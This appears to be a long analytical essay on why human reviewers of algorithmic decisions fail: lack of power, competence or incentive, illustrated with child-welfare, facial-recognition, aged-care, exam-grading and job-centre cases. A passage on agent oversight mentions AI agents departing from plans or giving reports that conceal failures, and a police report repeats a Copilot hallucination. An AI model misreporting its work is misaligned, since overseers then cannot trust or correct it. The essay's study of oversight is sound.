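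A reviewer limited to 30 seconds per file normally lacks power, because more knowledge or effort would not give her time to read the evidence. The time she needs depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. The type of failure also depends on how the limit is enforced. If the software moves on to the next file after 30 seconds, the reviewer lacks power, but if she can take longer and would lose a bonus for doing so, the failure is one of incentives.

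Fear and lack of time can also reinforce each other. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a decision-support tool, in a public algorithm register. The register emphasises that caseworkers have the final say, but a participant from a civil society organisation objected that it could not show the conditions in which they decide. They might be short of time, and might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in writing to quality-assurance staff. This is a plausible suggestion, not an observation of the office. The written justification is an incentive problem if the caseworker has time to write it. If it takes an hour and he has ten minutes per case, he no longer has the power to depart from the recommendation.

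An overseer can also suspect an error without being able to prove it. The AP imagines an assessor who interviews a job applicant and doubts her leadership qualities, although an algorithm has given her a nine based on her cover letter. The assessor may start to distrust his own judgement because he cannot explain it as precisely as a number. If he then accepts the score, he may be the only person who knows why. He may have changed his mind, which is a failure to recognise the error, or he may have kept his opinion but followed the score because it was easier to defend, which is a response to an incentive.

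### Matching the remedy to the failure

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one failure may do nothing about another. Suppose a caseworker recognises 60 of every 100 wrong refusals, can change half of those, and acts on half of the ones he can change. He corrects 15. Training that raised the number he recognises to 80 would raise his corrections to only 20. If the agency bars him from overriding the program, he corrects none, however well he is trained. Sterz and colleagues suggest that training can increase causal power by teaching people new manoeuvres, but this works only if the system has a control they can learn to use.

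Poland's job centres had several of these problems at once. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers could formally change the category. The EDPS reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on overrides, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Training on the algorithm's weaknesses could have helped advisers who were free to override it, but not those whose managers had banned overrides. The bans also show how failures pass down a hierarchy, since the managers' wrong incentives left advisers without the power to override.

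Some remedies do harm when applied to the wrong failure. Giving more authority to an official who cannot recognise errors lets him replace correct outputs with wrong ones. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer who deliberately overrides a university admissions system when it ranks people of colour highly. More power would make him more dangerous. Remedies can also conflict. Laux notes that rotating auditors makes it harder for developers to capture them, but may leave them too little time to build expertise.

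An authority that plants errors to measure its reviewers' accuracy can also use them to find out which kind of failure it has, by changing one condition at a time. If reviewers find the errors in 30 minutes but not in 30 seconds, they need more time. If they miss them even with 30 minutes and the full file, they need training or a clearer presentation of the evidence. If they find the errors in a confidential exercise but let similar ones through in their daily work, the authority should first check whether the software and office rules would have allowed them to make a correction. If so, it should find out what happens to staff who make corrections.

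## Overseers who cannot tell when the system is wrong

A caseworker who trusts a benefits program too much lets its wrong refusals through, while one who trusts it too little overturns correct ones. Both lack the competence to tell the program's mistakes from its correct outputs. An agency that warns its staff against trusting the program too much may lead them to trust it too little.

### Too much trust and too little

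Automation bias produces two kinds of error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) defines an omission error as missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error as acting on the system's wrong advice despite information that contradicts it. A caseworker makes a commission error if he follows a program's advice to refuse a housing-benefit claim when the payslips in front of him contradict that advice. He makes an omission error if the program overlooks a forged payslip and he pays the claim without checking. Omission errors are harder for an agency to find afterwards because the file contains no alert to go back to.

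The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, often begins when people see an algorithm fail. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on a system after it repeated the same mistake, and knowingly gave up accuracy to gain some control over its output. Giving people that control reduced their aversion, but being more willing to use a system does not make them better at spotting its errors.

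Whether people defer to a system too much or too little seems to depend on the task. Most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a cockpit or a disease in a patient, where someone could in principle establish the truth. Researchers have found aversion to algorithms mostly in forecasting, for example of sales, students' results or reoffending, where even an excellent model is often wrong. Complex tasks and time pressure also increase reliance on the machine, while having to justify a decision to others reduces automation bias. We would therefore expect police officers comparing two photographs to defer too much and judges deciding on bail to defer too little, which is roughly what the field studies have found.

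### When review adds more errors than it removes

Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers fix, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all cases in which reviewers fix an error, and the right side is the share in which they create one. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 cases, fix 40% of the wrong outputs and make 3% of the correct ones wrong.

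| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors fixed | 200 | 40 |
| Errors created | 285 | 297 |
| Errors after review | 585 | 357 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 41% | 12% |

These reviewers are 13 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one, but they still make the results worse because correct outputs are far more common. There are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one at an error rate of 5%, and 99 at 1%. In 10,000 outputs with a 1% error rate, reviewers who caught all 100 errors would still create 297 new ones, so training them to spot mistakes better would not be enough on its own. They would also have to leave more of the correct outputs alone. If they still caught only 40 errors, they could wrongly change no more than 40 of the 9,900 correct outputs, or 0.4%, without making the results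 worse.

With these values of *d* and *f*, review helps only if the system is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. An authority that buys more accurate software therefore cannot assume that its old review process is still worth having. It may not notice the change either, because reviewers override 4.9% of outputs in the first case and 3.4% in the second, a difference that would alarm few managers. But the share of overrides that are correct falls from nearly half to about one in eight.

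In practice, *d* and *f* would not stay constant. Reviewers who rarely see an error may start to override less often, which lowers both. If they stop overriding altogether, the review no longer affects decisions but still costs the authority money.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are all recommended refusals, so that reviewers fix errors by paying people who are entitled to the money and create errors by paying people who are not. If a wrong payment does one unit of harm and a wrong refusal does five, then at an error rate of 5% the reviewers prevent 1,000 units of harm and cause 285, which makes the review clearly worthwhile. At 1% they prevent 200 units and cause 297, and a wrong refusal would have to be more than 7.4 times as harmful as a wrong payment for the review to do more good than harm. Weighting errors by harm can also make review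 look worse, as when a judge considers recommendations to release defendants before trial and every mistaken override locks someone up unnecessarily.

### Checking a system that outperforms the checker

Authorities generally adopt a system because it does better than their staff in at least some respects, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Green applies her point to risk scores and argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

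If a reviewer decides every yes-or-no case for herself and overrides the program whenever she disagrees, review reduces errors only if she is more accurate than the program. Suppose the program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and she is right with probability *a* whatever it recommends. She then fixes a share *a* of its errors and spoils a share 1 − *a* of its correct outputs. By the review formula, review helps if *e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* > 1 − *e*. If the program is right in 95% of 10,000 cases and she is right in 90%, she fixes 450 of its 500 errors but spoils 950 correct outputs. That leaves 1,000 errors, the same number she would make without the program.

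The derivation assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on the cases the program gets right and those it gets wrong. A reviewer who is less accurate than the program can still improve the results if she overrides it only where she has information the program lacks. The caseworker with the payslips, for example, may be worse than the program at assessing 10,000 claims, but he can see that one salary stopped before the other began.

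Green reads the research as showing that people rarely make good use of opportunities to override an algorithm. In experiments that he and Yiling Chen published in 2019, an algorithm's advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were usually wrong when they departed from it, and they showed racial bias in how they used it. This is good evidence that people cannot judge a risk score by intuition. It is weaker evidence about officials with a full file, because a participant who sees only the facts that the algorithm has already used has no other information with which to correct it.

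### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six from the control rooms and the street for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). When the system found a match, officers compared the two images and decided whether to stop the person. An identity check then showed whether the match was right.

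Of the 42 matches that the researchers could analyse, officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight the right one. Even if every rejection was correct, the officers caught no more than 53% of the wrong matches (16 of 30).

Green quotes a later text in which the same researchers wrote that officers judged matches correct at three times the actual rate. This figure appears to compare the 62% of matches that officers accepted with the 19% that an identity check confirmed, which counts every unverified match as wrong. A fairer estimate is that between 31% and 46% of the accepted matches were right, depending on how many of the four missing people had been matched correctly. Officers were still much too confident, but perhaps by a factor closer to two than three.

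The trials cannot show how many wanted people the officers let go, because nobody checked the identity of people whose matches were simply rejected. Two cases suggest that they let some go. In Soho, an officer left the van and stopped a man who had been correctly matched, while a colleague was deciding from the apparent difference in age that the match was wrong. In Romford, the control room rejected a correct match that an officer on the street pursued with a handheld device.

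Fussey and Murray list the system's similarity scores for Soho and Romford, where a score of 0.55 or more triggered an alert. Officers there stopped eight people who had been correctly matched and nine who had been wrongly matched, though one of the nine turned out to be wanted for a different offence and was arrested. Had officers ignored the photographs and stopped only people scoring 0.61 or more, they would have stopped six of the eight and none of the nine. They would also have stopped one person whose match they rejected and nobody verified. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results makes the scores look more reliable, and 17 stops are very few, but these figures are not evidence that the officers' judgement improved much on the scores alone.

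The officers became more sceptical over time. They accepted the first seven matches they were able to act on, six of which were wrong, and first rejected a match midway through the third observed trial. Early briefings probably did not help, since officers heard that an alert was never sufficient by itself but also that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers learned from experience faster than staff in most public offices would, because an identity check showed within minutes whether they had been right, whereas a caseworker who refuses a claim may never learn whether it was valid.

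Some of the wrongful stops had other causes. At Stratford, matched people walked past the waiting officers within seconds, leaving hardly any time to compare images. At Romford, the team adopted a policy of stopping the person whenever those in the van disagreed about a match. Long quiet periods may also have contributed. One ten-hour trial produced a single alert, which officers wrongly accepted as correct.

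### Child-welfare staff and faulty scores

The best evidence that officials can resist a system's errors comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk model that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

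Some of the risk scores were wrong because database queries gave the model zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared both versions with what staff had done up to the end of 2017. Running this as an experiment would be unethical because it would mean deliberately giving false scores to people deciding whether to protect children.

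Staff took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have placed in the highest-risk group, and afterwards 71%. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the screen flagged as highest risk, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The contrast was sharper where the screen showed too low a score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the hotline staff had noticed real signs of risk.

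Staff were less good at protecting families from scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated reports with overestimated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. They still investigated 57% of the mistaken flags, although the call itself may have given them good grounds to do so.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to staff still having access to the administrative records. When the model received a zero, the person on the phone could look up the family's history. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers leave open whether people hired later would do as well. Both explanations fit the argument about information, but they also limit the finding. A score counted as wrong here if it differed from the one the model should have produced, and staff could correct it from the same records that the model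 should have used. If those records were biased, perhaps because officials had watched some families more closely than others, staff who looked them up would be relying on the same biased information.

### Judges, and advice that fits a stereotype

Green cites studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges frequently overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and so detained more people than the tool advised. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, the racial gap in detention widened after a risk tool was introduced, because judges in whiter counties followed it more often and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

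Some of these overrides may not be errors. A judge may know about a threat that the score leaves out, and once she has detained someone, nobody can observe whether he would have returned for trial. The racial difference is harder to justify this way, because the unrecorded facts would have to count against Black defendants in county after county. Judges may also detain people because they fear blame if a released defendant commits a crime, in which case some overrides would reflect incentives rather than competence.

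Judges can be more likely to spot a mistake in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where human errors had made some recommended sentences too high or too low. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly severe but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences, a difference that a single figure for *d* would not show.

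Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. Participants also did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. Selective adherence did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, conducted soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made them more cautious.

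If selective adherence occurs in an office, human review can make a fair program's outcomes unfair. Suppose the program wrongly refuses 100 claimants from each of two groups, and reviewers correct 60 of the errors in the first group but only 20 in the second. After review, 40 wrong refusals remain in the first group and 80 in the second, and an audit of the software alone would not detect the difference. Allegheny's staff showed no sign of selective adherence. Their investigation rate for the highest-risk reports rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with the poverty of the neighbourhood.

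### False text in a police report

With generative AI, the overseer checks sentences rather than a score, and a false sentence can look like a true one. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, considered whether Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters should attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police wrote a report for the group's meeting on 24 October. The report said Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

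The match had never taken place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), who heads the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that a member of the force told his inspectors the claim came from a search using Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". He also says that the most senior level of the force approved the report. Anyone could have checked the claim against a list of fixtures. But some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it, so the people best placed to catch the error may never have seen it.

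A reviewer who does not know that a sentence came from an AI tool has no special reason to doubt it. The force's leadership was in that position, or said it was. According to a Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database (2026), the chief constable first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search". He later apologised and named Copilot as the source.

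The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* overstates the error's role in the decision to ban the visiting fans. The group had already advised on 16 October that the fans should receive no tickets, and Cooke found that the police had not introduced the false match in their oral briefing that day. But he suggests that the commanders already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban, so the error may have influenced the decision indirectly. The group's chair also intended to use the written report to reconsider the question.

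The fictitious match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists, and he does not attribute the other seven to AI. For example, the force's report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam during an earlier Maccabi match, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200. Banning Copilot would have kept the fictitious match out of the report, but the report would still have been misleading. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias led the force to overstate the threat from the club's supporters. This resembles selective adherence, except that the officers accepted claims that fitted their expectations of football fans, whether or not the claims came from AI.

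### Agents, approval fatigue and loss of skill

An AI agent processing a benefit claim might request tax records, read payslips, query a database and draft a letter, asking an official to approve several of these steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this gives the same person two jobs, using the agent and overseeing it. People who are repeatedly asked for permission develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

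Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on each claim and each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. About 18% of claims will then contain at least one error. A conscientious reviewer who wrongly objects to 3% of correct steps would interrupt about 46% of the claims in which every step was right. Her colleagues will soon see her as an obstacle, and she may come to see herself that way.

Reviewers cope by looking for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues collect studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents relied on the agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People adopt these shortcuts because they are reasonable most of the time, but an agent can depart from its plan or give a report that conceals a failure, and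 a housing officer who reads only the agent's closing summary has no way to catch this.

Mitchell and colleagues claim that oversight "degrades the overseer". Bainbridge had already observed that operators lose skills they no longer practise, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. In the newer research that the paper reviews, prolonged use of AI is associated with weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. This research also suggests that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the knowledge they would need to check the AI's work. Experts are vulnerable too, particularly when they work just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language.

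The paper is an argument for redesigning agents and contains no new experiment, and much of the evidence on agents that it cites comes from programmers. Programmers can run the code and see whether it works, but a benefit officer who approves a wrong refusal gets no such signal, so the programmers' results may well understate the problem in public offices. The argument about skill also applies to Allegheny, where staff corrected faulty scores partly because they had spent years working without any scores. Every retirement leaves fewer people with the experience to correct faulty scores.

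### Explanations, training and deciding first

Green finds little support for the idea that officials catch more errors when a system explains its outputs, though many policies assume it. In studies he cites, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and some made people more trusting even when the prediction was wrong. In one case, participants put more trust in advice whose explanation had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Showing people a model's inner workings made them worse at detecting its mistakes.

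These studies date from 2021 or earlier, and explanations vary widely. An explanation is useful if it names a fact that the overseer can check and the overseer then checks it. "Refused because income exceeds the limit" merely repeats the program's conclusion. "Income calculated from two salaries, January to December" gives the caseworker something to compare with the payslips, and would probably have exposed the mistake in the housing-benefit claim. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same possibility about Allegheny, where the tool showed only a number. If it had listed its inputs, staff might have noticed the zeros. But they might equally have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records and missed more errors.

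Training has modest effects. Green cites research in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias, but the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The content of the training seems to matter. In an experiment with an AI-based dashboard, decision-makers checked the system's output more thoroughly when told about its errors, but not when reminded of their own responsibility. An agency might therefore do better to tell caseworkers that the program mishandles people who have changed jobs than to tell them that the final decision is theirs. But a general warning that "the system makes mistakes" could raise *f* as much as *d*.

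A more promising idea is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's advice. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. Green, who is otherwise sceptical, accepts that asking reviewers for a preliminary decision can improve results.

The earlier example shows how this could help. If a program is right in 95% of cases, a reviewer is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 1,400 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. Those 1,400 cases include 450 of the program's 500 errors. Always adopting the reviewer's answer would make the results worse. If the agency instead sent only the disagreements to a second reviewer, she could decide them with better results. Assuming she fixes 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of correct ones, she would fix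 180 errors and create about 29. The same reviewer did more harm than good when she had to check every case, but nearly a third of the disagreements contain a program error, far above the 7% at which review begins to help.

The method fails where the program and the first reviewer make the same mistake, for instance because both rely on an outdated tax record. It is also expensive, because somebody has to decide all 10,000 cases from scratch, which removes most of the savings that led the agency to buy the program. The expense may be justified for decisions about custody or taking children from their parents. For housing benefit, an agency could use the method on a random sample of claims, which would keep its caseworkers in practice and let it estimate how often the program is wrong.

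## Overseers who cannot or will not correct an error

Having reviewers decide before they see a program's advice improves the results only if they are able and willing to act on their own conclusions. A law, a manager or the software may prevent them from changing the outcome. Even if they can change it, they may know that an override means extra work and possible blame, while nobody will question an output they accept. In both situations, an authority with excellent, well-trained staff could still issue decisions that the staff believe are wrong.

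### Australia's aged-care assessments

Before an older Australian can get government-funded care at home, an assessor visits or phones her and records her health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. An algorithm converts the answers into a funding level, and a separate one sets her priority for care. Another official, the assessment delegate, then issues the decision. Since 1 November 2025, neither the assessor nor the delegate has been allowed to change the level of ongoing home support, even if both think it is clinically wrong.

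The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as "rules-based". Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three stages. The algorithm first classifies a person's ability to function, then accounts for how well their needs are already met, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than those of people with similar abilities. The legal rules set out the first two stages but not the statistical formulas used in the third.

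Assessors have an override button, and the system prompts them for a reason when they press it. But the department's manual allows them to use it only to place someone in residential care or on a short-term pathway, such as end-of-life care, and not to move a person from, say, level 3 to level 4. The department makes no exception for First Nations clients, but suggests culturally appropriate tests for them within the questionnaire. It reasons that the rules prescribe the criteria for each level, so officials have no legal authority to approve a different level.

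The department also planned to monitor use of the button and to raise any misuse with the assessors' employers as part of managing its contracts with them. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. But those five-year contracts are worth A$1.5 billion in total, and an assessor whose employer depends on one has good reason not to use the button, even when the manual might allow it.

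The classification is in substance a fully automated decision based on information that people collect. Formally it is decision support, because a delegate signs every decision, but the delegate can influence the funding level only by checking the answers and asking for errors in them to be corrected. The department stresses that assessors use clinical judgement when they complete the questionnaire and choose among its 11 validated tests. An assessor who misses the signs of dementia, for example, may change the result. But clinical judgement cannot correct the result when every answer is right and the result is still wrong, perhaps because no question covers the fact that makes the case unusual.

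Motor neurone disease seems to have been such a case. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that the tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with the disease needed care as they rapidly deteriorated. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for them. If assessors had been allowed to, they could have made the same correction on the day they met these clients.

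She might also be tempted to change the answers until the algorithm produces the level she thinks is right. Her client would benefit, but the record would be false. The department intends to use the algorithm's results to refine it, so a ban on overrides can hide the disagreements that would show where the algorithm fails.

### The case for removing the override

The department defends the algorithm by citing data from a three-month trial in 2023. It collected 22,002 assessments and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review them. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its opinion relied partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision, and examining whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person was outside its remit. The trial therefore offers little support for removing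 human decision-makers.

Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that they had expected to exercise clinical judgement over the algorithm's outputs, and that Lynda Henderson, who served on the group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal. The department's talking points for phoning assessment organisations on the eve of the launch included an answer for anyone who objected that "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

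The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He agreed that the current law does not let assessors replace the results, and recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute a decision when the outcome was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier, unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme.

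In its reply, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A department official had written a year earlier that the tool was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both may be right, since experts could examine the formula only if they had access to it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

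Nobody has established how often the algorithm is wrong. The Ombudsman did not test its clinical results. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, said at a press conference that people had sought a review of less than half a per cent of about 250,000 assessments in the first half of the year (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Minister Butler, doorstop*, 2026). But a frail person who cannot see how her answers led to a funding level may not realise that she has grounds for a review, and she has only 28 days to request one.

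Liao reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of the decisions they ruled on. Most of the other completed requests had been withdrawn or had no legal standing. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so 59% is a poor estimate of the error rate across all assessments. But it does show that a low rate of complaints can coexist with many mistakes in the assessments of people who complain.

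There is a serious argument for restricting overrides. Aged-care funding is limited, and the department wants people with similar needs to receive similar support. An assessor meets her own client but not the others in the queue, so she may be too generous, and another client may then wait longer. This argument supports recording, auditing and perhaps capping overrides, but not banning them completely. Rae himself accepts that the tool does not give an appropriate outcome in a small number of cases.

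The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation. It pointed instead to a narrower escalation process for complex cases, which the government expects to start in January 2027. In August, Rae suggested that someone such as the "system governor" might decide the escalated cases, with clinical input. Escalation would let somebody correct an error, but the assessor would have to persuade that person, who would not have met the client. An opposition bill before the Senate would go further by letting qualified assessors change the output themselves. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

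### England's 2020 exam grades

Ofqual's grading formula also took in expert judgement and then left the experts unable to change the result. When the pandemic closed England's exam halls in 2020, teachers sent in a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes Ofqual used the ranking and disregarded the predicted grades. Its formula first calculated how many of each grade a school should receive. For A grades in one subject, it was

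share of As = *H* + *m* × (*N* − *O*)

*H* is the share of the school's recent students who received an A. *N* is the share of this year's students who would be expected to get an A, given their earlier exam results, and *O* is the same prediction for those recent students. The difference between *N* and *O* adjusts for a stronger or weaker year, and *m* reduces the adjustment if some students' earlier results were missing. Ofqual then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

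If 10% of a school's students usually got an A, an average class of 20 would receive two. The student ranked third would miss out, even if her teachers were certain she deserved an A. If the class's earlier results raised the expected share to 15%, and none of those results were missing, the class would receive three. Her teachers could move her up the ranking only by moving another student down, so they could choose who suffered from an error but could not correct it.

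For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' grades because the statistics were too unreliable. So whether a teacher's knowledge of a student counted depended on how many others were studying the subject. The results came out on 13 August. Four days later, the government abandoned the formula and gave students their teachers' grades if these were higher.

That gave teachers all the power they had lacked, but it led to grade inflation. The share of A-level entries receiving one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to almost four in ten. Teachers had good reasons to be generous to students they knew, and a formula no longer limited the grades they could give. Ofqual could have sought a compromise, such as letting schools put forward a limited number of students for individual review, though it would have had little time to review them before universities filled their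 places.

### Buttons, minutes and screens

A caseworker whose only control is a stop button can do little about individual errors. If a program decides 500 benefit claims a day and she notices one wrong refusal, she can prevent it only by delaying the other 499 decisions. Most of those are probably right, so she would be sensible to leave the program running. A stop button is useful against a fault that affects many claims at once, but to correct a single decision she must be able to hold that case back and replace the result. Stopping an AI agent may not undo an error either, because the agent may already have changed a record or sent a letter.

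Lack of time can limit corrections just as strictly. Let *T* be the minutes in a reviewer's working day, *n* the number of files she has to finish, *r* the minutes she needs to read each one and *k* the extra minutes that an override takes. The most overrides she can make in a day is

(*T* − *n* × *r*) / *k*

Suppose an overseer has 420 minutes to review 60 files. Reading each file takes five minutes and writing up an override takes another 20, so she has time for six overrides. If the program is wrong in nine files, three errors will go uncorrected even if she spots them all. Training her to read faster would help a little, but cutting the write-up to ten minutes would let her correct all nine.

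Software may give officials no way to record a different decision. In Australia's welfare system, Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider a jobseeker's individual circumstances before cancelling payments. The responsible agencies did not update their software, which went on cancelling payments automatically between April 2022 and July 2024, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. Officials therefore had a legal discretion they could not use. The department that failed to put the change into practice had developed the legislation itself, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The aged-care assessors have the opposite problem, because the law forbids an override that their software would accept. Checking whether an overseer has power therefore means checking the law, the office's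 instructions and the software, since any one of them can take it away.

Less obvious obstacles can also keep a caseworker from correcting an error. She may have to choose a reason for an override from a menu that does not include hers, or the program may recalculate the score overnight and restore the refusal. She may explain why the refusal is wrong in a comment box that nobody reads. A manager who looked only at the screen design would conclude that she could intervene. A better test is to plant a known error, ask her to correct it, and check a week later what the claimant would have received.

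### When an override is not worth the risk

A reviewer with the power to override still has to decide whether to use it. Let *p* be her confidence that the system is wrong, as a number between 0 and 1. If she overrides and is right, she receives some credit, *c*, which may be praise or just the satisfaction of having helped somebody. If she is wrong, she receives blame, *b*. The override costs her effort, *e*, either way. If she accepts the output, nothing happens to her. She will then override only if

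*p* × *c* > *e* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose she is 60% sure that a refusal is wrong, and that credit is worth 2, effort 1 and blame 3. The left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the right side is 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2. She lets the refusal stand, although she thinks it is probably wrong. Rearranging the formula gives the confidence she needs before an override is worth her while:

*p* > (*e* + *b*) / (*c* + *b*)

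Here that is 4/5, or 80%. If a longer form raised the effort from 1 to 2, the figure would be 100%, and she would never override, even when certain.

The claimant needs the reviewer to override at a much lower probability of error. If a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong payment, overriding does more good than harm, on average, whenever *p*, the probability that the refusal is wrong, is above one in six (about 17%). Between 17% and 80%, overriding is in the public's interest but against the reviewer's. This conflict can arise even if she is neither lazy nor callous and is quite good at estimating *p*.

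Workload and output targets mainly affect *e*. If the office counts completed files and each takes five minutes, a caseworker who spends 20 minutes on an override completes four fewer files. Unequal blame affects *b*. If she approves a payment against the program's advice and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, her manager will ask why she ignored the warning. If she accepts a wrong refusal, she can say that she followed the system, and often nobody will discover the error.

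In some jobs, staff expect more blame for wrongly following a program than for wrongly overriding it. Suppose a program recommends releasing a defendant, and the judge expects 9 units of blame if she releases him and he commits a crime, but only 1 if she detains someone who would have behaved well. If we ignore effort and credit, she will detain him whenever she is more than 10% sure that the recommendation is wrong. This may partly explain why American judges so often overrode recommendations to release. The same model predicts too few overrides in a benefits office and too many in a bail court, so an authority has to know which error its staff tend to make before it tries to encourage or discourage overrides.

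The model leaves out a good deal. Nobody assigns numbers to praise and blame, and many officials correct errors because they regard it as their job, even when doing so harms them. This professional pride can be counted as a large *c*, but if *c* can be adjusted afterwards to fit any behaviour, the model explains very little. It is more useful for predicting the direction of a change. An office that makes overrides slower or riskier should expect fewer of them, including fewer correct ones.

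### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Poland's job centres came close to the outcome the model predicts. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three categories using their answers in an interview. People in the third category, those rated furthest from finding work, had access to few forms of support. In 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that advisers had changed the category in 0.58% of cases.

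That is 58 changes in every 10,000 decisions. The program is unlikely to have been accurate enough to explain so few changes, because it used a short interview to predict something as uncertain as a person's chances of finding work. If the program was wrong in 5% of cases, advisers corrected at most 12% of its errors, and fewer if some of their changes were mistaken. The true error rate is unknown, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with different support.

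The advisers' working conditions may explain why they intervened so rarely. In the model's terms, their heavy workload raised the effort of an override, their managers' disapproval raised the blame, and a category that sounded scientific may have lowered *p*. The managers who discouraged or banned overrides had similar incentives, because a job centre that often departed from a national system would have to explain itself, while one that never did would attract no attention.

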